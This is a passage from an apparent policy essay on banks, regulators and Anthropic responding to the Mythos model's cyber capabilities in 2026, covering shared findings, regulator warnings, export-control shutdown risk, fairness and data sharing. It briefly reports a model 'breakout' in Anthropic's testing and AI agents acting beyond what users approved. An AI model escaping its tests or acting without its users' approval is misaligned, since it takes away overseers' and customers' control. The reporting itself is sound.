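Anthropic lifted the restriction in May. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that partners could then tell regulators, other companies and the public what they had found. Congressman Josh Gottheimer published a letter calling for this change on the same day, but Anthropic had already told its partners about the change. By July, Bank of America was using Mythos to test its own systems and sharing the results with other banks, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *美银CEO加入担忧行列，警告Mythos正威胁金融系统安全*.

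On 15 May the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority told firms to take "active steps" against cyber-attacks that use frontier models, but added no new rules. In July the Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, published reports on the danger to finance (PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026)).

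By October the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. Anand and colleagues base these reports on unnamed sources, including an executive at a large European bank who feared major damage to financial markets within six months.

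*The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (CNBC, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve was still asking for access to Mythos in mid-July, though it had helped call the April meeting that warned bank chiefs about the model. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh told the Senate that the Fed did not decide who could use it. The Fed therefore could not run Mythos on its own systems for at least three months after warning the banks.

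### Why cooperation worked, and how far it went

Cooperation on security was easier partly because it let JPMorgan protect its own money and let Anthropic show that its most dangerous product also helped defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned from the start to work with the government, which it was also fighting in court over the Pentagon's restrictions on the company.

Software flaws are also unusually easy to agree on. Engineers at a bank and an AI laboratory can run the same attack and see whether it works, even if they disagree about the chance of human extinction or the meaning of "safety". Security teams already had rules for reporting flaws privately and allowing time for repairs. Because many banks use the same software, one bank's repair can protect others without revealing the first bank's commercial secrets.

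The arrangement still depends on others' permission. In June, Anthropic temporarily disabled Mythos 5 to comply with a US export control order. A bank that relied on the model for its defences could have lost access without having any say in the decision.

The groups show some signs of cooperating beyond security. The new limits on banks' own agents came from studying accidents at laboratories, and they help with misalignment as well as hacking. In *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*, Crosman (2026) had drawn a similar lesson in August from Anthropic's testing incidents. In *Anthropic cracks Claude's black box open. Banks may benefit*, Cao (2026) suggests that Anthropic's research into how Claude produces its answers could help banks with governance. A bank would still have to show that the research explains its own system's decisions.

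Fairness is largely missing from this exchange. Anthropic's May report on Glasswing describes flaws, repairs and a fraudulent $1.5m transfer that Mythos helped a partner bank stop, but it describes no tests of how security measures affect different customers. Such tests will matter more as banks decide whether customers may let AI agents use their accounts. Mills (2026) reports in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* that JPMorgan and other banks have taken steps to block these agents, which may do things their users never approved. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks banks should let customers grant, limit and withdraw an agent's access.

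A bank has a good security reason to block AI agents, but it may also profit if customers can't use them to find a better savings rate. Blocking them could be especially hard on a blind customer who finds an agent easier to use than the bank's website. A security team could miss this, while a responsible-AI reviewer would probably ask about it.

Banks are also reluctant to share specialised knowledge that would help laboratories' models work better in finance, because they fear it would help to train future competitors, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026). This makes it harder to test whether a model that behaves well in the laboratory also does so in a bank. A bank could run the tests itself on past card disputes and send the laboratory only the scores. The laboratory would learn that its model fails on, say, 21% of difficult disputes, but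 it might not know what to fix without seeing any of them.
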